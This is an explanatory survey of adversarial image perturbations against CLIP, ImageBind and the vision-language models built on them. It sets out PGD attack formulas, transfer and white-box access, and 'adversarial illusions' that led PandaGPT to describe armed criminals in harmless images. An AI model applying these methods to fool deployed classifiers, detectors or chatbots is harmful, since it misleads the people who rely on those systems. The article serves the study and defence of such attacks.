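# Small Input Perturbations and Vision Foundation Models: How CLIP, ImageBind and the Systems Built on Them Are Fooled

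## What are CLIP and ImageBind, and what is a small perturbation?

A vision foundation model is a large neural network that developers pretrain on a broad collection of images and others reuse in many applications. Much of this reuse relies on the model's encoder, which turns a picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that represents what the picture shows. Search tools, classifiers and chatbots work from the embedding rather than the pixels. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known model of this kind. ImageBind, which Meta released in 2023, also turns sound, heat and motion data into embeddings that can be compared directly with those of images.

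An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model give a wrong output. In a photograph, it is usually a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Researchers have known about the problem in image classifiers since 2013. The problem matters more in a shared encoder, because a wrong embedding causes errors in any software that uses it.

### How CLIP learns from captions

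CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Both produce vectors of the same length, so images and text share a joint embedding space, where related inputs should lie close together. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them, without anyone labelling the data for the purpose.

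Their first attempt was a network that predicted the words of each caption. It learned slowly because people write such varied things next to a photograph. So they switched to the easier task of matching each picture in a batch to its text. This made learning about four times as efficient, judged by how fast accuracy rose on ImageNet, the standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

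Closeness in the embedding space means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Take a batch of N pairs, and write uᵢ for the embedding of image i and vⱼ for the embedding of text j, both scaled to length 1 so that their dot product equals the cosine. The contrastive loss for matching images to texts is then

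L(image→text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(uᵢ·vᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ / τ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct text for image i among the N texts in the batch. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches zero. A second term does the same with images and texts swapped, and training minimises the average of the two. Each training step therefore pulls the N true pairs together and pushes the N² − N false pairs apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives about 1.07 billion possible pairings per batch.

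τ is the temperature, a number adjusted during training. Dividing by a small τ turns small differences in cosine into large differences in probability. Radford and colleagues limited this scaling to a factor of 100. At that limit, if one of two candidate texts has a cosine 0.03 higher than the other, it gets about 95% of the probability, so CLIP can give a confident answer based on a small difference in angle.

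### Classifying without training

Once the two encoders exist, they can sort pictures into categories that nobody trained them on. This is zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each category, by default "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder embeds all of them. The image encoder embeds the picture. The answer is the label whose embedding makes the smallest angle with the picture's, or in symbols

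predicted label = arg maxₖ cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

where φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder, x the picture and tₖ the sentence for label k.

CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training examples. This matched the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that had trained on those examples. The wording of the sentences also affects accuracy. Using the default template instead of bare category names added 1.3 points, partly because a bare name can be ambiguous (in ImageNet, "crane" can mean a machine or a bird), and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

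The text embeddings serve as the weights of a linear classifier, so changing the list of labels gives a different classifier without retraining. But every such classifier receives the image only as the vector φ(x), so a perturbation that moves φ(x) far enough can disrupt all of them at once.

OpenAI published CLIP's weights, and others have built on its design. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's current family of CLIP-style encoders, which beat their predecessors at zero-shot classification and at supplying visual features to language models.

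### ImageBind: one space for six kinds of input

*ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) extends CLIP to sound, depth, thermal images and motion by pairing each with ordinary images. Video comes with a soundtrack, depth and thermal cameras often record alongside ordinary ones, and a head-mounted camera can carry motion sensors. ImageBind therefore doesn't need captions for these inputs, or data in which all of them occur together, which hardly exists.

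ImageBind starts with a trained image encoder of 630 million parameters and a trained text encoder of 302 million, both from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. These two are frozen, meaning their weights don't change, while new encoders are trained for audio, depth, thermal images and motion readings. Each new encoder is trained with the contrastive loss given above, but the images are paired with, for example, sounds or depth maps instead of captions. The audio encoder converts a two-second clip to a spectrogram (a picture of frequency against time) and processes it much as an image encoder processes a photograph.

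ImageBind was not trained on sounds paired with text, but the two still align because each aligns with images. Girdhar and colleagues call this emergent alignment. On a test with 50 classes of sound, ImageBind picked the right text label 66.9% of the time. AudioCLIP, an earlier model that was trained on sounds paired with text, scored 68.6%. Girdhar and colleagues also found that a stronger image encoder improved recognition of sound and depth, as one would expect if the alignment depends on images.

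This design has two consequences for an attacker. First, for still pictures, ImageBind is the OpenCLIP encoder, with the same weights and scores. Second, software that accepts one kind of embedding will accept the others, and it can accept a misplaced embedding in the same way. Girdhar and colleagues took an object detector that finds things by text description and replaced the text embedding with that of a barking sound. The detector located the dog without any retraining.

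ImageBind was a research prototype, and it had many successors by 2026. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026) lists several open models that put text, images and audio in one space. *Fusion Embedding* (2026), which still treats ImageBind as the natural comparison, names Google DeepMind's Gemini Embedding 2 as the closest commercial equivalent. Gemini Embedding 2 also puts documents and video in the same space.

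### How a language model gets its eyes

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. The simplest recipe is the one behind LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built from CLIP's image encoder and an open language model called Vicuna. The encoder cuts a picture into square patches and produces a grid of feature vectors Z. A learned matrix W then converts each of them to the size of a word vector:

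H = W · Z

The language model receives the vectors in H as if they were words in the prompt. Liu and colleagues first trained W alone, then trained it together with the language model, keeping the CLIP encoder frozen throughout. All the information LLaVA gets from a picture therefore passes through the original CLIP weights, which anyone can download.

Recent models still use this recipe. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) connects a SigLIP 2 encoder to Qwen3 language models, with a small two-layer network in place of W. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 vision-language models from 70 encoders and three language models. In the first stage of training, they froze the encoder and trained the connecting layer.

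This is no longer the only way to build a multimodal model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most multimodal models still use a pretrained encoder, but that developers have moved from freezing it to updating it. Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch along with the language model, and recent models from Google's Gemma team and Thinking Machines Lab have no separate encoder. In the paper's controlled experiments, an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one for the same total computation. If developers act on that result, fewer products will share an encoder, and attackers will have less reason to expect the downloadable model to match the one inside a product.

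### What counts as small

To a computer a colour picture x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Ordinary image files store each number in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, so one level is a step of 1/255. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to x. The usual rule limits its largest entry:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

This is the l-infinity constraint, and ε is the perturbation budget. x + δ must also remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) use budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 in *Robust CLIP*.

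A perturbation that is tiny in each value can be much larger in total. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these encoders, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. At ε = 4/255, each can change by at most 4 levels out of 255. If every value changes by the full amount, the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squares) is √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.09. This is close to the length of 6 produced by turning twelve pixels from pure black to pure white.

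*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of why this is enough. Suppose one unit in a network computes a weighted sum w·x of its n inputs, and the weights have average size m. Adding δ changes the sum by w·δ. If each input can change by at most ε, the sum increases most when every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The total increase is then εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays fixed. For the image above, the increase is about 2,361 times the average weight size.

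If we instead add random noise of the same strength, moving each value up or down by ε with equal probability, most of the effects cancel. When the weights are all about equal in size, the typical shift is εm√n, or 6.09 times a typical weight, which is 388 times smaller than the shift from the chosen perturbation. Nearly all of that larger shift therefore comes from the perturbation's direction. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported a similar difference in an early experiment on handwritten digits. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, still left 51% of them correctly classified.

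Deep networks are not linear, so the calculation is an idealisation. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that networks behave linearly enough over small distances for the argument to apply to them. Theorists have continued to study the question, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). The l-infinity budget only approximates whether two images look the same, and testing how well it does so requires experiments on human viewers.

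### What the attacker wants and knows

A budget alone does not define an attack. One also has to say what counts as success. In an untargeted attack any wrong output will do. For CLIP as a classifier, with true label y, that means

arg maxₖ cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(tₖ)) ≠ y

In a targeted attack the attacker names the wrong output in advance, and the result must equal that one label. This is a much stricter test: on ImageNet, 999 labels satisfy the untargeted condition and one satisfies the targeted condition. Neither goal needs labels at all when the victim is an encoder. An untargeted attack can push the embedding away from where it started, and a targeted one can pull it towards the embedding of a chosen sentence or sound. (Readers of the older literature should take care with the word. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples, and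 call a chosen wrong output "error-specific".)

Then there is access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute anything from them. Biggio and Roli treat this as the worst case, useful for finding out how bad things can get. A black-box attacker lacks the weights. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, distinguish three ways to proceed without them:

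- compute the perturbation on an accessible surrogate model and hope that it carries over, which is a transfer attack;
- send the victim model many queries and adjust the picture according to the replies;
- start from a transferred perturbation and refine it with queries.

A "black-box" attacker usually knows something about the model. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking an image model knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what task it performs. The distinction between black-box and white-box attacks is even less clear for systems built on CLIP. A company may keep its language model secret, but if the system uses a public image encoder, the attacker has white-box access to the part that processes the picture.

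All of this concerns attacks on a finished model. Tampering with the training data, known as poisoning, is a separate problem.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats three steps.

1. Run the current picture through the model, measure the error with a loss function, and take the gradient with respect to the pixels. The gradient tells, for each of the 150,528 values, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss.
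2. Move every value a small fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project back into the budget: set any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit.

In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with α for the step length and Π for the projection, one round is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

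If a value starts at level 120 and the budget is 4 levels, it must stay between 116 and 124. If a step would move it from 124 to 125, the projection returns it to 124. Under the l-infinity constraint, projection consists only of clipping each value to its allowed range.

The attacker computes the gradient by backpropagation, as in training, but uses it to change the picture while keeping the weights fixed. In a targeted attack, the attacker measures the loss against the chosen output and changes the picture in the direction that reduces the loss. The loss doesn't have to involve labels. For example, Zhang and colleagues ran PGD on ImageBind with a loss of one minus the cosine similarity between the perturbed input's embedding and the target's.

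To test how well PGD finds the worst perturbation, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients will probably not do much better, which the evidence supports but does not prove. Every image on which PGD succeeds is a confirmed failure of the model, but a stronger attack may succeed on others. Accuracy measured under PGD is therefore an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy against the worst perturbation within the budget.

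### Where the idea came from

Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past linear filters. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, introduced a gradient-based attack on several common types of classifier. Also in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found the effect in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the change of smallest Euclidean length that would produce a chosen label, and made a network classify a set of quite different photographs as "ostrich". They also noticed that networks trained separately, even on different data, often failed on the same perturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search with a single step along the sign of the gradient. This fast gradient sign method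 is PGD stopped after one round. Mądry and colleagues then put attack and defence into one formula, in which training minimises the highest loss an attacker can cause, and trained networks on PGD-perturbed images. Their network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy under white-box PGD. Nearly four years later, Radford and colleagues trained CLIP without adversarial perturbations. They altered the training images only by resizing them and taking a random square crop.

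## How badly do undefended image encoders fail, and why does scale not fix it?

An attacker who has CLIP's weights can make it misclassify practically every picture without changing any pixel value by more than 2/255. Schlarmann and colleagues tested ViT-L/14, the CLIP encoder used in LLaVA, on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, which range from photos of pets and cars to satellite images and tissue scans. The perturbations reduced zero-shot accuracy from 74.9% to 0.0% on ImageNet and from an average of 73.1% to 0.0% on the other 13 datasets.

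Schlarmann and colleagues used a standard attack, APGD, which is a version of PGD with an automatic step length. They ran it twice on each image, for 100 rounds each time. The first run maximised the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. When a model is very confident, the gradient of that loss can shrink to almost nothing, and the attack stalls. The second run therefore used the targeted DLR ("difference of logits ratio") loss. This loss divides the gap between the correct label's score and a chosen wrong label's score by the spread among the top scores, so multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change it. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model still labels it correctly after both runs.

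PCAM, the tissue dataset, has only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. CLIP scores 52.0% on unchanged scans, barely above chance, but under attack it falls far below chance and gets nearly all of them wrong. On STL-10, which has ten easy classes, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.0%. The highest accuracy on any dataset at 2/255 was 0.1%, on sketches, and that fell to zero at 4/255.

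In other tests, undefended CLIP keeps a little accuracy. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports that it averaged 2.69% accuracy over 15 datasets under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that includes APGD. Accuracy was 0.00% on ten of the datasets, including ImageNet, but 16.23% on STL-10 and 11.72% on Caltech101. Both of these datasets contain clearly distinct objects, so an attack probably has to move an embedding further to change the predicted label. Such images still aren't safe, since Schlarmann and colleagues reduced accuracy on STL-10 to zero.

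### Do other encoders do better?

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tests the image encoder without any text, so errors can't come from matching pictures to text. The encoder receives a reference picture and two candidates, and the candidate with the higher cosine similarity to the reference counts as its choice of which looks more like it. A choice is correct if it matches human judgement. The attacker perturbs only the reference picture. Guessing would score 50%.

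| Encoder | Task | Budget | Unchanged | Perturbed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 13 zero-shot datasets | 2/255 | 73.1% | 0.0% | Schlarmann and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Which picture is more similar? | 4/255 | 81.7% | 0.0% | Croce and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Which picture is more similar? | 4/255 | 85.1% | 0.0% | Croce and colleagues |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | Which picture is more similar? | 4/255 | 90.2% | 1.1% | Croce and colleagues |

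DINO is an image encoder from Meta that learns from pictures without captions. It was the best of the three on unchanged pictures but failed almost as completely as CLIP on perturbed ones, so captions and text encoders are not the cause.

The evidence on DINO's successor, DINOv2, is mixed. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that a white-box attack designed without regard to the downstream task easily rotates DINOv2's features by almost 90 degrees, causing classification and segmentation (labelling each pixel) to fail completely. But *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) describes detectors of AI-generated images built on frozen encoders, and white-box PGD succeeded at most 62% of the time against the DINOv2 detector. The paper attributes this to the stability of DINOv2's feature space, which is hard to reconcile with the rotation result. More likely, the detector depends on directions in the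 embedding that are harder to move, since it only has to separate real images from fake ones. An attack success rate as high as 62% still means the detector is far from robust.

There is little evidence on newer encoders. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) includes SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, and measures how much evidence of the attacker's chosen target a perturbed image contains. SigLIP scored between 0.08 and 0.35 at every perturbation budget, about the same as undefended CLIP. Four CLIP encoders trained to resist perturbations scored between 3.3 and 5.0 at a very large budget. This measure is not accuracy, so we can't infer from it how often SigLIP would mislabel a picture.

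A literature search up to December 2026 found no white-box test of SigLIP 2, DINOv3, MetaCLIP (Meta's rebuilding of CLIP's training data) or Meta's Perception Encoder, though one may exist. There are tests with random noise. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) fine-tuned DINOv3 to find doctored regions in photographs, and the strongest random noise it tried lowered the model's F1 score, which combines missed regions and false alarms, only from 0.907 to 0.892. This is a good result for a forensic tool, but it is little evidence of robustness to attack, because random noise is a far weaker test than a computed perturbation of the same size. Until someone runs a white-box test, it is sensible to assume that these encoders fail as CLIP and DINO do.

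### Good with sketches, helpless against attackers

People use the word "robust" for two different quantities. Let c(x) be 1 if the model classifies picture x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Natural robustness is an average over changes T that happen in the world, such as blur, odd lighting or a change of medium. Worst-case robustness is a minimum over everything an attacker could do within the budget:

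natural: average over T of c(T(x))

worst case: minimum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of c(x + δ)

CLIP copes well with ordinary changes in images but fails almost completely under adversarial perturbations. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which CLIP resists common corruptions better than other models. Schlarmann and colleagues report that ViT-L/14 scores 87.9% on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and 59.6% on black-and-white sketches. When the same encoder is attacked with perturbations of 2/255, which leave the images looking unchanged, its accuracy falls to 0.0% and 0.1%.

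*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) is the widest recent survey of natural robustness. They tested 36 models on six kinds of change: shifts of colour and contrast, two families of geometric masks laid over the picture, pasted-in objects, standard corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions. They call these changes "attacks", although none was optimised against the models and most are plainly visible. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after the change. The largest DINOv2 had the lowest rate, 10.3%, with the large SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models close behind. Models trained by contrastive learning, as CLIP is, averaged 27.9%, compared with 34.3% for ordinary supervised classifiers.

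Six volunteers who sorted masked pictures into ten categories did better still, with accuracy above 93% even under the heaviest mask. Under that mask, the best models misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people got right, but this gap is small compared with the one at 2/255. A developer can learn something useful about ordinary use from good results on sketches and blur, but almost nothing about how a model handles attacks.

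### How far the linear argument goes

In a linear model with n inputs, a perturbation that follows the signs of the weights shifts a score √n times as far as random noise with the same per-value limit ε, or about 388 times for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. That figure assumes that the weights are equal in size and that the noise moves every value by the full ε. If the noise is instead uniform between −ε and ε, it is weaker on average and the factor rises to 672. If the weights follow a bell curve, the factor falls to about 310. The factor also grows with picture size, reaching 582 at 336 by 336 pixels with equal weights. No reasonable choice of assumptions brings it near 1, so DINOv3's small response to random noise is very weak evidence about how it responds to adversarial perturbations.

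Goodfellow and colleagues supported the argument with two kinds of experiment. The first used a linear model, a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits perturbed by a quarter of the range from black to white. That perturbation is huge by the standards of photographs, but people can still read the digits. The second used a deep network that classifies all ten digits. A single step along the gradient's sign, which is the best possible attack only if the model is linear, made it misclassify 89.4% of the images. If the network were strongly curved over such distances, one straight step should have fooled it much less often.

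This argument establishes how far the score moves, but not how far it has to move to change the model's answer. Natural pictures also line up with the weights to some degree, so the score of an ordinary picture can grow with n as well, and in that case a large n alone does not show that the model is easy to fool. With CLIP, an attacker has to move the score very little. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a natural photograph typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with a vague matching caption such as "an image of a cat", only about 0.05 more than white noise has with the same caption. Because of CLIP's temperature, a gap of 0.03 between two labels is already enough for a confident answer.

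### Too many concepts for the space

A newer line of work applies similar reasoning inside the network. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles. Researchers call this superposition. If aᵢ is how strongly concept i is present and vᵢ its direction (scaled to length 1), then reading off concept j gives

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ)

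The sum is interference from the other concepts. In natural pictures most of the aᵢ are zero, so the interference stays small. An attacker can slightly change many unrelated concepts at once, in a combination that no photograph would produce, so that their interference adds up in the same direction.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on small synthetic networks whose geometry they could control. They derived the best perturbation from the concept directions and compared it with the one PGD found. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 with 6 classes represented in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. They also found the predicted patterns in small vision transformers trained on standard image datasets. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*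 (2025) reports compatible results in toy models and a small ResNet, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and they did not test CLIP. But the idea fits CLIP well, because users can write any number of labels and the text encoder has to represent them all in a few hundred dimensions.

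### Features that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to the data rather than the model. They define a feature f as any function that maps a picture to a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has perturbed every picture to lower it as much as the allowed perturbations permit. They claim that ordinary datasets are full of useful but non-robust features, which are faint patterns that do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training for accuracy does not distinguish these from robust features.

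Their main experiment is ingenious.

1. Take each training picture, say a dog, and pick another class, say cat.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary classifier answer "cat".
3. Relabel the picture "cat". To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled from start to finish.
4. Train a fresh classifier on it and test that classifier on normal, correctly labelled pictures.

On CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%, the new classifier reached 63.3% when the new labels were random. Visible traces of the new class might have leaked into the pictures, so Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version that gave each class its own fixed wrong label. A classifier that relied on visible content would then do worse than chance, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must have carried information that helps classify real pictures.

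This is strong evidence for supervised classifiers, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that it carries over to CLIP. Li and colleagues took non-robust features from a supervised model and tried to learn from them by other methods, including contrastive learning on pairs of pictures. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive encoder kept only 43% of the accuracy it had with natural pictures, against 79% when it learned from robust features. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Ilyas and colleagues had trained fairly robust classifiers by ordinary means on pictures cleaned of non-robust features, but Li and colleagues found that these pictures gave little protection under stronger attacks.

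The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Li and colleagues extracted their features from supervised models, so contrastively trained models could well learn brittle shortcuts of their own. But the 2019 experiment was not done on CLIP and should not be cited as if it were.

### How much of image space counts as a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues did test CLIP, and their explanation is geometric. They ask how large the set of pictures is that a model confidently assigns to one concept. For CLIP they define it as every possible picture whose cosine similarity with the caption is at least 0.6, twice what a real photograph usually gets. To sample the set they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the similarity passes the threshold, with no limit on the size of the change. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over with the participation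 ratio

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the variances along the samples' principal directions. It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line and n if it is equal in every direction.

For CLIP ViT-B/32, the images that matched a concept filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while natural pictures of the same scenes filled about 20. A caption of random letters gave the same result as "a photo of a bedroom", and all the sampled images looked like static. If the images that count as a bedroom spread in nearly every direction, then any image is close to one of them. Across 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the same study found, as expected, that the more robust the network, the fewer dimensions its concepts filled. The concepts of the most robust network still filled about 250, compared with about 10 for natural images.

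It is debatable how much this explains. Each sample starts as a different noise image. If a short step is enough to reach the threshold, the samples keep most of the variety of that noise, and the measured dimension comes out high. The high dimension and the short distance may therefore largely reflect the same fact, and the correlation doesn't show which causes which. The dimension is still a measure of how much CLIP accepts that no person would.

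### Nothing in the training asks for stability

All of these accounts leave room for the same question: why doesn't training remove the weakness? The plainest answer is that the loss contains no term for it. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the pictures as they are. Training against perturbations minimises something else:

ordinary: average of L(x)

adversarial: average of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ)

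CLIP's contrastive loss depends only on how well the embeddings of the training pictures match those of their captions. An encoder can reach a very low loss even if changing a picture's pixel values by a few levels drastically changes its embedding. Goodfellow and colleagues made this point about supervised training in 2014, arguing that a large enough network can represent a function that resists perturbations but must be trained to do so.

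Adding random noise to the training images is not enough either. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit network with every pixel randomly moved up or down by the full budget, its error rate on perturbed digits was 86.2%, hardly better than the original 89.4%. Training on computed perturbations lowered it to 17.9%. Random noise in a high-dimensional space almost never points in a harmful direction, so it rarely gives the network harmful examples to learn from.

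For CLIP, the best evidence that the loss is missing a term comes from changing the loss and little else. Schlarmann and colleagues briefly trained the same ViT-L/14 further on perturbed images, using about 0.2% of the computation of the original training, and the average at 2/255 rose from 0.0% to as much as 45.9%. This result is compatible with the other explanations. Linearity, interference and brittle features explain why the weakness arises, and the missing term explains why training doesn't remove it.

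### More data, more parameters

There is no particular reason to expect more training images or parameters to remove worst-case instability if the loss never penalises it. Scale does help with natural changes. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a line to the attack success rates of their 36 models and found that the rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times as many training images, and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many parameters. But large models are usually trained on large datasets, so the two effects are hard to separate. When the researchers fitted both at once, the reduction associated with ten times the data shrank to 0.46 points, while the reduction for ten times the parameters was still 12.5 points.

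Increasing the training set from the original CLIP's 400 million pictures to SigLIP 2's 22 billion would lower the failure rate by about 5.5 points on the first estimate and by less than one on the second. Quality seems to matter more. DINOv2 trained on only 142 million carefully selected pictures, yet it beat models trained on 155 times as many. Most CLIP models did worse than the size of their datasets would predict, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of pictures and captions collected from the web. These results cover only visible, unoptimised changes. Zimmerli and colleagues left gradient-based attacks to future work, so their trend lines can't be used to predict the worst case.

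The per-encoder results are few but clear. In Croce and colleagues' test, CLIP ViT-L/14 had nearly three times the parameters of ViT-B/32, while ViT-B/32 had five times the training data (2 billion pairs against 400 million). Both scored 0.0% at 4/255, so neither advantage gave any protection at the budgets researchers normally use. Testing whether one is slightly more robust than the other would require budgets well below 2/255.

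A larger encoder may even be worse. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compared DINOv2 encoders of 22, 86 and 304 million parameters as detectors of manufacturing defects, under PGD at 8/255. The smallest did best, and its lead was wider under attack than on clean images. The paper suggests that deeper networks amplify a small change in the input as it passes through more layers. Size did not help here, but this is weak evidence that it does harm, because the test covered one task with a defence switched on, and small DINOv2 encoders were already the best choice for that task on clean images.

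## How can a perturbed image be given any chosen meaning in ImageBind?

In a joint embedding space, an attacker can choose where a perturbed picture's embedding lands, as well as push it away from its original position. Zhang and colleagues use the term "adversarial illusion" for a picture or sound that seems unchanged to a person but whose embedding is close to that of an input the attacker chose from another modality (kind of input). In one demonstration, they aligned a Magritte painting of an apple with his sentence "Everything we see hides another thing". The attack doesn't need a photograph of what the sentence describes, and there may not be one.

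### The objective

The attacker uses PGD to minimise one minus the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the target's:

L(δ) = 1 − cos( φ(x + δ), ψ(t) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where ψ encodes the target t, for instance a sentence. The cosine ignores the lengths of the vectors, which is useful because ImageBind scales its sound and text embeddings differently. The formula contains no list of labels, search index or image generator, so the attacker needs the encoder and nothing else.

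For their main test, Zhang and colleagues took 100 ImageNet pictures and shuffled the labels, so that each picture got a random false target. This is harder than letting the attacker pick convenient targets, such as one breed of dog for another. The attack succeeds if zero-shot classification returns the assigned label. They ran the same test on AudioCLIP.

### Closer than a true match

In ImageBind, a picture and its correct caption have an average cosine similarity of only 0.29, an angle of about 73 degrees, compared with 0.09 for a picture and a random label. Contrastive training only requires the right caption to score higher than the wrong ones, and it leaves images and texts in separate regions of the space, a separation researchers call the modality gap. Zhang and colleagues call the similarity of genuine pairs organic alignment, and the similarity an attacker produces adversarial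 alignment.

| Picture and label | ImageBind: similarity | ImageBind: label chosen | AudioCLIP: similarity | AudioCLIP: label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, true label | 0.29 | 67% | 0.14 | 27% |
| Unchanged, false label | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| 1/255, false label | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| 4/255, false label | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| 16/255, false label | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

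Changing each pixel value by at most one brightness level is enough to make a picture twice as similar to its false label as a genuine picture is to its true one. ImageBind matches the changed pictures to their false labels more often (93%) than it matched the genuine pictures to their true ones (67%). The table here follows the paper's table, which gives AudioCLIP's similarity at 1/255 as 0.356, while the paper's text gives 0.37.

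### Why it fools tasks the attacker never saw

If the perturbed image is at an angle a from the target caption, then by the triangle inequality for angles, any caption more than 2a from the target is further from the image than the target is. At a perturbation size of 16/255, a averages about 17 degrees. At that angle, the image is closer to the target than to any caption whose cosine similarity with the target is below 0.83, so only near-synonyms of the target can be closer. This holds for any list of labels, including one written after the attack.

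With a perturbation of 1/255, the angle is about 55 degrees, which is too large to guarantee anything. The attack still works 93% of the time, because the other labels rarely gain as much similarity as the target does.

Image generators use the embedding differently, since they draw from it instead of comparing it with labels. Zhang and colleagues fed illusions made at 16/255 to BindDiffusion, which generates pictures from ImageBind embeddings, and had a separate classifier label the output. It gave the attacker's label as its first guess for 64% of the generated pictures, and among its first five for 92%. For pictures generated from unperturbed photographs, it named the true label only 42% and 64% of the time. The likely reason is that an illusion sits close to the embedding of a bare label, which describes the class more cleanly than a photograph does. (The paper says it used only photographs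 that BindDiffusion could redraw recognisably, which is hard to square with the 42%.)

The same classifier, which is not built on ImageBind, correctly labelled 77% of the perturbed photographs themselves, compared with 85% before the perturbation, and gave none of them the attacker's label. So the false meaning was specific to ImageBind and was not visible in the picture.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on text generation with PandaGPT, a chatbot that takes ImageBind embeddings as input. They perturbed thermal images to align them with the phrase "A criminal with a gun", then asked PandaGPT what was in them. Because PandaGPT handles thermal embeddings badly, they used ImageBind's ordinary image encoder for these images. They then used GPT-4o to check whether the answers described anything unsafe. None of the answers about unperturbed images did, compared with 68% of those about perturbed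 images according to the paper's table, or 64% according to its text.

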